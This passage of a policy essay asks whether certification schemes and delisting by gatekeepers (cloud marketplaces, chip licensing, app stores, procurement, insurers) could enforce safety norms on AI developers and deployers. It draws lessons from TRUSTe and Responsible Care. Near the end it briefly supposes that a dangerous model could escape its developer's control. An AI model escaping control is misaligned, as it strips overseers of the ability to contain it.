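Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list against Perplexity's wishes, whereas a company that wants a certificate applies for it, usually pays for it and shows it to customers. Losing the certificate can still be a penalty, but only if the certifier keeps checking the company and is willing to withdraw it from a paying client. In two older schemes that researchers have studied, one for websites and one for chemical companies, certifiers almost never withdrew a certificate.

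### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. A site declared that its practices met TRUSTe's rules and then displayed the seal, often on its sign-up or checkout page. Microsoft and eBay used it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were safer than others, using ratings of about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh e-mail address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a test computer and scanned for spyware.

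Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

Sites certified by a rival seal, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better, with only 3 failures among 287. But about 7 would have failed at the rate for uncertified sites, so the difference could be chance, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate suggested that certified sites did worse. The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal had some value is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine vetted applicants more closely, but slowly. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

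In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. That is compatible with Edelman's result because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail or spyware, so a site could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a customer who saw the word "trust" beside a form probably took it to mean more than an accurate privacy policy.

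TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

The Federal Trade Commission had endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to regulation. In November 2014 it acted against the certifier, TRUSTe, alleging that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of its advertised annual rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, and had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

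### Why a cheap certificate attracts the wrong companies

Economists call the pattern in Edelman's data adverse selection. In insurance, the classic example, the people most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. Similarly, a certificate that is easy to get is most useful to a company with something to hide.

A seal should raise a customer's trust only if honest sites are more likely to hold it than dishonest ones:

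P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A well-informed customer who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

An invented example shows how much checking would be needed to reverse this. Suppose that it costs $8,000 to apply for a seal. An honest site, which most customers trust already, would gain $5,000 in extra sales from it, and a dishonest site would gain $20,000. If the certifier passes everyone, only the dishonest site applies. To keep it away, the certifier must catch it with a probability d large enough that

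(1 − d) × $20,000 < $8,000

so d has to be above 60%. Removal has a similar effect, because a certifier that revokes the seal halfway through the year halves what the dishonest site gains.

The honest site in the example still doesn't apply, because it will pay for the seal only when customers have learned that dishonest sites can't get it. Customers learn slowly, which can keep a bad seal in business for years. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that hoped to avoid regulation, and later members could benefit from those companies' reputations. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 1.8% of those certified in January 2000 did, and 3.4% of those certified in January 2006. Edelman applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, so these figures are accurate only if the sites had not changed.

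### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association, which had about 180 members, made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes included more than 100 management practices, but they set no targets for pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the company's chief executive.

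The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

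Large, well-known companies were more likely to be members, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry cut its emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which would mean that membership protected companies from criticism.

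Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. In the estimates that compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was not statistically significant. But in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants, using a method that corrects for the kind of company that joins, and estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme.

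The industry responded by adding outside checks and a procedure for disciplining members. King, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports signs of improvement, including more members with systems for reducing toxic waste. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that after outside certification began in 2005, members' emissions fell no faster relative to other plants than they had before. Emissions are closer to what the public cares about than the number of members with waste-reduction systems. Certifying that a company follows a code can't do much for the environment if the code sets no limit on pollution.

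### The EU's list of signatories

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission lists the companies that sign it.

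Signing the code is easy, since a senior executive only has to send in a form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories get a simpler way to show compliance, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Other companies must show compliance by their own means and can expect more requests for information and access to their models. The Commission also promised to treat signatories' early lapses as good-faith delays.

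The first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had already said it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

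This is nearly the opposite of adverse selection. A company is bound by the law whether or not it signs the code, and signing adds promises to keep, so the code offers little protection to a company that expects to break the rules. But several of the small firms on the first list, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, are not known for building general-purpose models, and they may have valued being listed alongside Google.

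Eight of these small firms later disappeared from the list. According to the European Commission, the list had 28 names in April 2026, including these eight, and 21 in August. The Commission gave no reason. The firms may have left by choice, since a signatory may withdraw at any time, or officials may have removed them because they had no model the code could apply to. The Commission's guidance contains no procedure for removing a signatory that breaks the code, and no well-known developer has left the list.

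The law threatens AI companies more than certificates or ratings do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

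Companies that signed still face questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) adds that companies still partly decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. The Commission's position resembles that of TRUSTe, which relied on what sites reported about themselves, but the Commission can also demand documents and run its own tests.

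### Certificates, grades and licensed verifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It requires a policy, risk assessments, named responsibilities and regular reviews. An independent auditor checks these arrangements, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also hold certificates.

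A company chooses and pays its auditor, as TRUSTe's clients did, although national accreditation bodies supervise the auditors. Like Responsible Care, the standard covers how a company manages risk but does not limit how much risk its models may pose. An auditor can withdraw a certificate, but there appears to be no public case of a major AI developer losing one. A company that lost its certificate would mainly risk losing sales, because corporate buyers ask suppliers for such certificates.

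The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, instead grades companies whether or not they want it. For its *AI Safety Index*, outside experts read the evidence on each company and give it marks in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. The evidence comes from public documents and from a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. These are the overall grades in the first three editions:

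| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | – | D− |

Five of the six companies in the first edition had a better grade a year later, but this doesn't show that the index caused the improvement. The institute changed its indicators between editions, from 42 to 33 and then 35, so part of the rise may come from the method. Meta and xAI also published safety frameworks in February 2025, which probably helped their grades, but they had promised to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first index came out.

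Companies cannot be removed from the index, and an F harms only their reputation. The index is therefore closer to a warning list without a gatekeeper than to a certificate. A buyer or an insurer could strengthen it by refusing to deal with companies below a certain grade.

Some legislators have proposed creating such a consequence by law. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries the models caused. The bill did not become law that year, so there are no removals to examine.

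A legal shield would be a much stronger incentive than a seal on a website. It would also be most valuable to the developer most afraid of being sued, and verifiers competing for clients might be lenient to attract them. To address this, the bill let the attorney general withdraw a verifier's designation, for instance if the verifier lost its independence from the industry. The FTC fined TRUSTe eight years after the first missed recheck, so this safeguard would depend heavily on how quickly the attorney general acted.

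### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The government did not set up a body to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

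17% × 16 ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

A zero means that a company had published nothing that counted, so some of the 11 may protect their weights well but say little about it, as a security team might prefer. The study also has no comparison group, so even a perfect score could come from a company that would have done the same without signing. King and Lenox tried to solve this problem by following non-members too.

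Safety frameworks are a better test, because companies write down in advance what they will do and outsiders can see when the text changes. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

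Anthropic held its ISO certificate and had signed the EU code when it changed its framework. Neither prevented the change, and no certifier withdrew anything, since neither scheme requires a company to promise a pause. A company that keeps a promise to pause alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. That explains the change better than a loss of interest in safety does, but it also means that such promises are least reliable when competition is strongest.

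Companies continue to make pledges. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). As with Responsible Care before its reforms, the commitments may change what some signatories do, but there is no obvious way to tell which ones or to expel the rest.

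### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also cited the February decision on pauses. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

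Another signatory was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had given Anthropic the best grade of any company in its first two editions and tied it for the best in its third. The two judgements are compatible, because a C+ can be the highest grade when every company does badly. But a buyer would get opposite advice from them, since the index suggests choosing Anthropic over most of its rivals and the statement names only Anthropic.

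The organisers' timing was good, because Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day to about $97, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

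We can't measure the statement's effect from these prices. Researchers usually measure the effect of news on a share by comparing its price just before and just after, and subtracting the movement of the wider market. But Anthropic had no market price before the statement, and afterwards its shares moved so much that a modest effect would be invisible. A 5% loss in the company's value would have been about $87 billion at the first day's price, and the swings that followed were several times larger.

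The share price might also be a poor measure of the statement's effect. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build a powerful technology first, and an investor could agree with all of it and still buy the shares, because winning that race might be very profitable. Researchers deciding where to work, customers who chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety, and legislators are more likely to respond, but no public figures yet show whether any of them have.

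The statement therefore resembles Beall's list of predatory publishers more than it does a removal from Web of Science. It can embarrass the company it names, but no gatekeeper's rules refer to it. Anthropic also has no agreed way to clear its name. Restoring the promise to pause might satisfy some of the safety researchers who signed, but hardly those who want faster progress.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, so Anthropic's place may have been settled before the statement appeared, but the organisers did not withdraw it.

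## Could a delisting scheme enforce norms on AI developers and deployers?

No gatekeeper yet consults a list of AI companies the way universities consult Web of Science. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is the bill that comes closest to creating such a list.

### Proposals to license, register and suspend

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and join a public registry. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire an independent verification organisation,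 a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a company has done enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

The suspension has features that most warning lists of predatory journals lack. The order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the suspension. At a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order.

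The US government has already suspended a model without such a scheme. On 12 June 2026 it used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) takes no firm view on whether the order was wise, but objects that the company had no due process.

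Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, also found that an earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation would have let a developer hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the auditor's recommendations. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power closes this gap only in extreme cases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

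Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the developers they checked could pay them. Bullock said such evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, which is the problem TRUSTe's seal had. After critics objected, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

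Anthropic had seemed more willing to accept exclusion in June, when it proposed testing modelled on aviation. Under its proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, whereas OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The June proposal also covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026), but the October draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Still, there is a fair argument for requiring a court's approval first, because it would protect a company from an order like the one against Fable 5.

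The states have moved faster, but their laws carry few consequences. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, covers private verifiers but doesn't require any developer to hire one, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but Bullock expects them to be weak because the developers will choose and pay their auditors.

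Kalkar and colleagues think a verifier's finding should apply to one version of a system in one use, and never to a developer or brand in general, because an update or a new setting can change the risk. This is a strong objection to delisting whole companies for unsafe products, since a buyer learns little about a company's coding agent from a test of its medical chatbot. But a penalty on a single version hardly deters anyone who can release the next version a month later.

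The solution may be to treat products and conduct separately. A system's safety depends on its version and use, so a list should name the system. A company that lies to its verifier or refuses to publish a document is itself at fault, so a list can fairly name the company.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a legal benefit for developers in good standing. A developer could choose to join a licensed private body that audits it once a year. In return, nobody could sue it for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, and the body could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the rules. Removal could be a very large loss, but the incentive depends on victims of misuse losing the right to sue certified developers.

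### What would a list need?

Evidence from academic journals suggests that delisting changes conduct when outsiders can see the breach and gatekeepers act on the list without making a fresh decision. The listed organisation must also lose a lot, with no easy way to return or to replace what it has lost. Nobody should be able to intimidate the list-keeper.

AI laws often lack the first step of enforcement, a way to detect breaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 of which named no way to detect a breach. The bodies that would keep a list also have little power. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds.

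US federal contracting already has an automatic gatekeeper. The government keeps a public list of companies it has barred from contracts, usually for no more than three years. Contracting officers must check the list and normally can't make an award to a company on it. Before barring a company, an agency ordinarily has to notify it and let it respond. Congress or the agencies could make a serious breach of an AI norm a ground for listing, and thousands of officials would then enforce the bar without having to judge the company themselves.

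A public body that keeps the list is harder to intimidate than a single librarian. But the political leaders who oversee it could choose which norm it enforces, as the defence department did with Anthropic. American developers could also claim that requiring a licence for a model restricts free speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval process with proper procedural safeguards should survive this challenge.

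### Who could shut an AI company out?

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which many developers train and run their models, and sell those models to other businesses through their own marketplaces. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Google's platforms already grant access customer by customer and can revoke it. Google's customers must complete an extra consent step before they can use Anthropic's most advanced models.

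*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes legally requiring cloud companies to keep records, check their customers and act against those that break the rules. Cloud companies can already tell, without reading confidential data, whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing it has used.

Cloud providers' financial ties to the leading developers make it harder for them to enforce norms. By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total at least $269 billion. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would risk its investment and one of its largest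 contracts.

The same companies also build models that compete with Anthropic's, so they might be tempted to exclude it, as well as protect it, for bad reasons. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that depending on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. Amazon can't easily use its ownership to improve Anthropic's conduct either, because Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to its strategic business partners, according to its *Form S-1* (2026).

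None of this applies to small deployers. A cloud company loses almost nothing by closing a small deployer's account, so it can enforce norms easily but is also likely to make careless mistakes.

Chip suppliers could act before a dangerous model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments make access to the latest chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a cryptographic licence to take part in a very large training run. A regulator would issue licences only to developers that had passed an audit, and could end a licence by not renewing it.

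Chip makers earn their money from the developers they would have to refuse, so a government would have to compel them to do it. Refusing new sales would also do little about the chips a developer already has. The licence could apply to those chips only if manufacturers had built it into them.

Apple and Google control what most people install on their phones through their app stores. Removing a small app has little effect on them, and users rarely notice. Leading chatbots are harder to remove because many users expect to find them. Google also has its own chatbot, Gemini, which competes with the others in its store, and Apple has offered ChatGPT through Siri since 2024. Apple's warning to xAI over Grok shows that a store can put pressure on a well-known company, but Apple did not remove the app. Removal would do little harm to a company that sells mainly to businesses over the internet.

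Websites that host AI models for download have a similar power, since they can remove models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, which use licences, access restrictions and automated checks to deal with harmful uploads. Models are hard to moderate because they can contain harmful material and also be general tools, so the host can't know what each user will do with them. Removing a model also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

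**Public procurement.** A government can write norms into its contracts. An executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025 and a budget office memorandum that December set conditions for companies selling language models to US agencies, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026). Governments don't depend on any one developer for revenue, although a department may depend on a developer's model. But a government contract can be too small to give the government much leverage over a large developer. Anthropic could afford to lose its defence contract, whereas a deployer that sells software only to public hospitals or schools could go bankrupt if it lost those customers.

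An insurer can refuse cover, charge more for risky conduct, or require certain safety practices. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs these powers against moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else will pay. Insurers have sometimes spread good practice and funded safety research, but they have also sometimes underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks they could do the most good against catastrophic risks, but only if the law required developers to buy cover.

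Without such a law, a leading developer could do without insurance. Anthropic, for example, held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would have reason to watch the others, since it would share the cost of a rival's disaster. But the mutual would depend entirely on the companies it might have to exclude, and a company's competitors would decide whether to exclude it.

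Large corporate buyers have real leverage over AI developers. Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers had no long-term contract, so they could leave at any time. But a company that has built its products on one model has to pay to switch, and it may care more about the model's abilities than about its maker's conduct. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for certifying AI, replies that labels in other industries gained force from the surrounding laws and market conditions. That reply mostly supports the objection. Universities looked at the indexes because promotion rules required it, and corporate buyers will probably need a similar requirement from a regulator or an insurer.

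### Why developers and deployers need different treatment

The leading developers are few, and their customers can't easily find an equal substitute for their best models, so a gatekeeper that excludes one of these developers hurts itself. In publishing, by contrast, an author who lost one journal could usually find another, and Clarivate lost nothing when authors left the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*. The leading developers also can't avoid exclusion by taking a new name, because everyone would know who had built the model.

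Deployers are easier to delist than developers. Thousands of companies sell chatbots, photo editors and hiring tools that run on somebody else's model, and a store or cloud company can drop one with little effect on its own business. The model's supplier can also cut off access. But a deployer can return under another name, and if every commercial supplier refuses it, it can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published it for anyone to run) on its own computers.

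The FRONTIER Act's registry would require developers to disclose who ultimately owns them. This would make it much harder to evade a delisting by renaming, but the requirement applies only to the largest developers, which would gain the least from a new name. Ownership disclosure would be more useful in a list of deployers.

The deterrence condition, p × s × R × T > g, shows how much these differences matter. In the two illustrative cases below, the chance of listing is 20%, the listing lasts a year, and the breach is worth 10% of yearly revenue. These three numbers are invented. Revenue then cancels out, and the breach stops paying only when

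s > 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%

The small deployer sells a photo-editing app, earns $2 million a year and gets 90% of that through one app store. The deployer could make another $200,000 by secretly selling its users' photographs.

In this example, the leading developer earns $32 billion a year, about double Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Cloud marketplaces bring in 48% of that, as they did for Anthropic, split among three marketplaces at 16% each. A customer that loses access through one marketplace may buy the same model through another or from the developer itself.

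| Illustrative case | Revenue lost if listed | Expected loss at 20% | Gain from the breach | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer off the app store for a year | $1.8 million | $360,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Deployer back under a new name in a month | $150,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Developer off one marketplace, three quarters of its customers there buy elsewhere | $1.28 billion | $256 million | $3.2 billion | No |
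| Developer off one marketplace, none buy elsewhere | $5.12 billion | $1.02 billion | $3.2 billion | No |
| Developer off all three marketplaces, none buy elsewhere | $15.36 billion | $3.07 billion | $3.2 billion | No, narrowly |

The app store can deter the deployer as long as the deployer can't come back. If it can return within a month, even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because the $150,000 loss is smaller than the gain. Delisting by one marketplace is much too weak to deter the developer, and delisting by all three falls just short even on the unrealistic assumption that no customer finds another way to buy.

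Delisting by one marketplace would, however, be enough to enforce any norm that costs the developer less than $256 million a year (0.8% of its revenue) to follow. It could also reduce the developer's sales elsewhere if customers there lost confidence in the developer's name, as seems to have happened at MDPI.

Fines don't have this weakness, because a company can't avoid a fine by selling through another channel. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million over a year, which is 1.1% of the example developer's revenue. The limit for defying a suspension order would be $10 million a day, or about 11% of revenue over a year. That would outweigh the $3.2 billion gain if the government was certain to notice, and an open refusal to obey would be very hard to miss.

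### The antitrust limit on joint exclusion

The marketplaces would hurt a developer most by excluding it together, but doing so would also carry the greatest legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may usually refuse to deal with another for its own reasons, but an agreement among several companies to refuse is much more suspect, especially if some of them compete with the company they exclude.

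In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the American Gas Association had twice refused its seal of approval to a new gas burner, and gas utilities that belonged to the association then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer claimed that the association's tests were not objective and that makers of rival burners had influenced them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the tests were biased, but it held that the manufacturer could sue, because a group boycott is still subject to the law even when it is based on a safety seal.

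*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in a safety code that many states and cities adopted as law. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The maker of the plastic conduit sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Lobbying a government for a favourable law is generally immune from antitrust claims, but that immunity did not protect the steel companies because they had packed a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

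An AI list that Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to enforce against a rival developer would look uncomfortably like both cases. The list-keeper could reduce the risk by publishing measurable criteria in advance and keeping the developer's competitors out of the decision. It should also give its reasons and hear appeals, and each gatekeeper should decide for itself whether to use the list. These steps make it easier to show that the exclusion serves safety, and an appeal can correct an error before the developer loses much business. The published reasons would also help the list-keeper defend against a defamation claim.

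In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court treated the market power of a buyers' cooperative as more important than whether it had given an expelled member a hearing. Three cloud companies with most of the market would therefore face serious antitrust questions about a joint delisting scheme, even if their procedure were fair.

Congress could remove much of the antitrust risk by requiring the exclusion itself or by writing an exemption. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would renew a law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust concerns.

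### Three norms compared

**Respecting no-crawl instructions.** A crawler that ignores a website's robots.txt file usually does so repeatedly, so a list-keeper has many chances to catch it. Cloudflare's trap with unpublished domains showed one way to do this, but also how hard it is to prove who sent a disguised request. A gatekeeper can block a listed crawler within minutes, in time to prevent further copying, though this can't remove what a developer has already used in training.

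The list's weakness is that being on it may do little harm to a crawler's owner, as was probably the case for Perplexity. Website owners could strengthen the list by letting crawlers in good standing read pages that are closed to other crawlers.

Companies also disagree about whether the norm covers an assistant that fetches a page for a user. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that certified assistants should have protected access to online platforms, and that the certifier should distinguish a documented technical risk from a platform's wish to keep intermediaries away. It recommends published standards, appeals and emergency suspension, and warns that platforms or established AI companies could capture the certifier. The proposal would restrain platforms as well as assistants, which matters when a retailer like Amazon wants to keep out a rival shopping tool.

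**Publishing safety documents.** Anyone can check on the day of a model's release whether its developer has published a safety framework, so the chance of detection, p, is close to 100%. Writing the document costs a leading developer very little compared with its revenue. Even one marketplace could enforce this norm by refusing to sell any new model whose developer is missing from a public registry until the developer files.

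California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring them. But Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms. If a delisting scheme checked only whether a framework existed, developers could stay listed by doing the same, and the scheme would repeat the mistake of Responsible Care.

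A list-keeper could set minimum contents for filed frameworks, as the Commerce Department could under the federal bills, and then check a sample of the claims. California's law combines disclosure with checks by public bodies, an approach that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes. False claims would take longer to find than missing documents, and the list-keeper could act only after someone found them. The norm fits developers better than deployers, although a store could require deployers to use only models with a filed framework.

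Delisting is least suited to enforcing a norm against training dangerous models, because outsiders can't easily detect a breach before training is finished. A cloud company can tell that a customer is using a huge amount of computing power, but not whether the resulting model will be able to help design a weapon. The developer may find out only when it tests the finished model. By then, even if the developer never sells the model, a thief could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could escape the developer's control. The gain from the breach may also be enormous if the developer expects the model to put it ahead of every rival, while delisting can't cost a company more than its revenue, which might be far less than the harm.

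A verifier with access to the company's records might notice warning signs during training. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development and internal use as well as sales, so the government could in principle step in before release. But the government would be relying on a legal order and a verifier inside the company, and a list of past offenders would add little.

An approved list could take effect earlier if chips required a licence before a large training run. The developer would have to pass its audit to get the licence, and a lapsed licence would stop the next run without anyone having to prove harm. This would work only for chips with the licence requirement built in and for runs large enough to need a licence. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it. The law could therefore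 fail to cover a dangerous model if a developer learned to train it with less computing.
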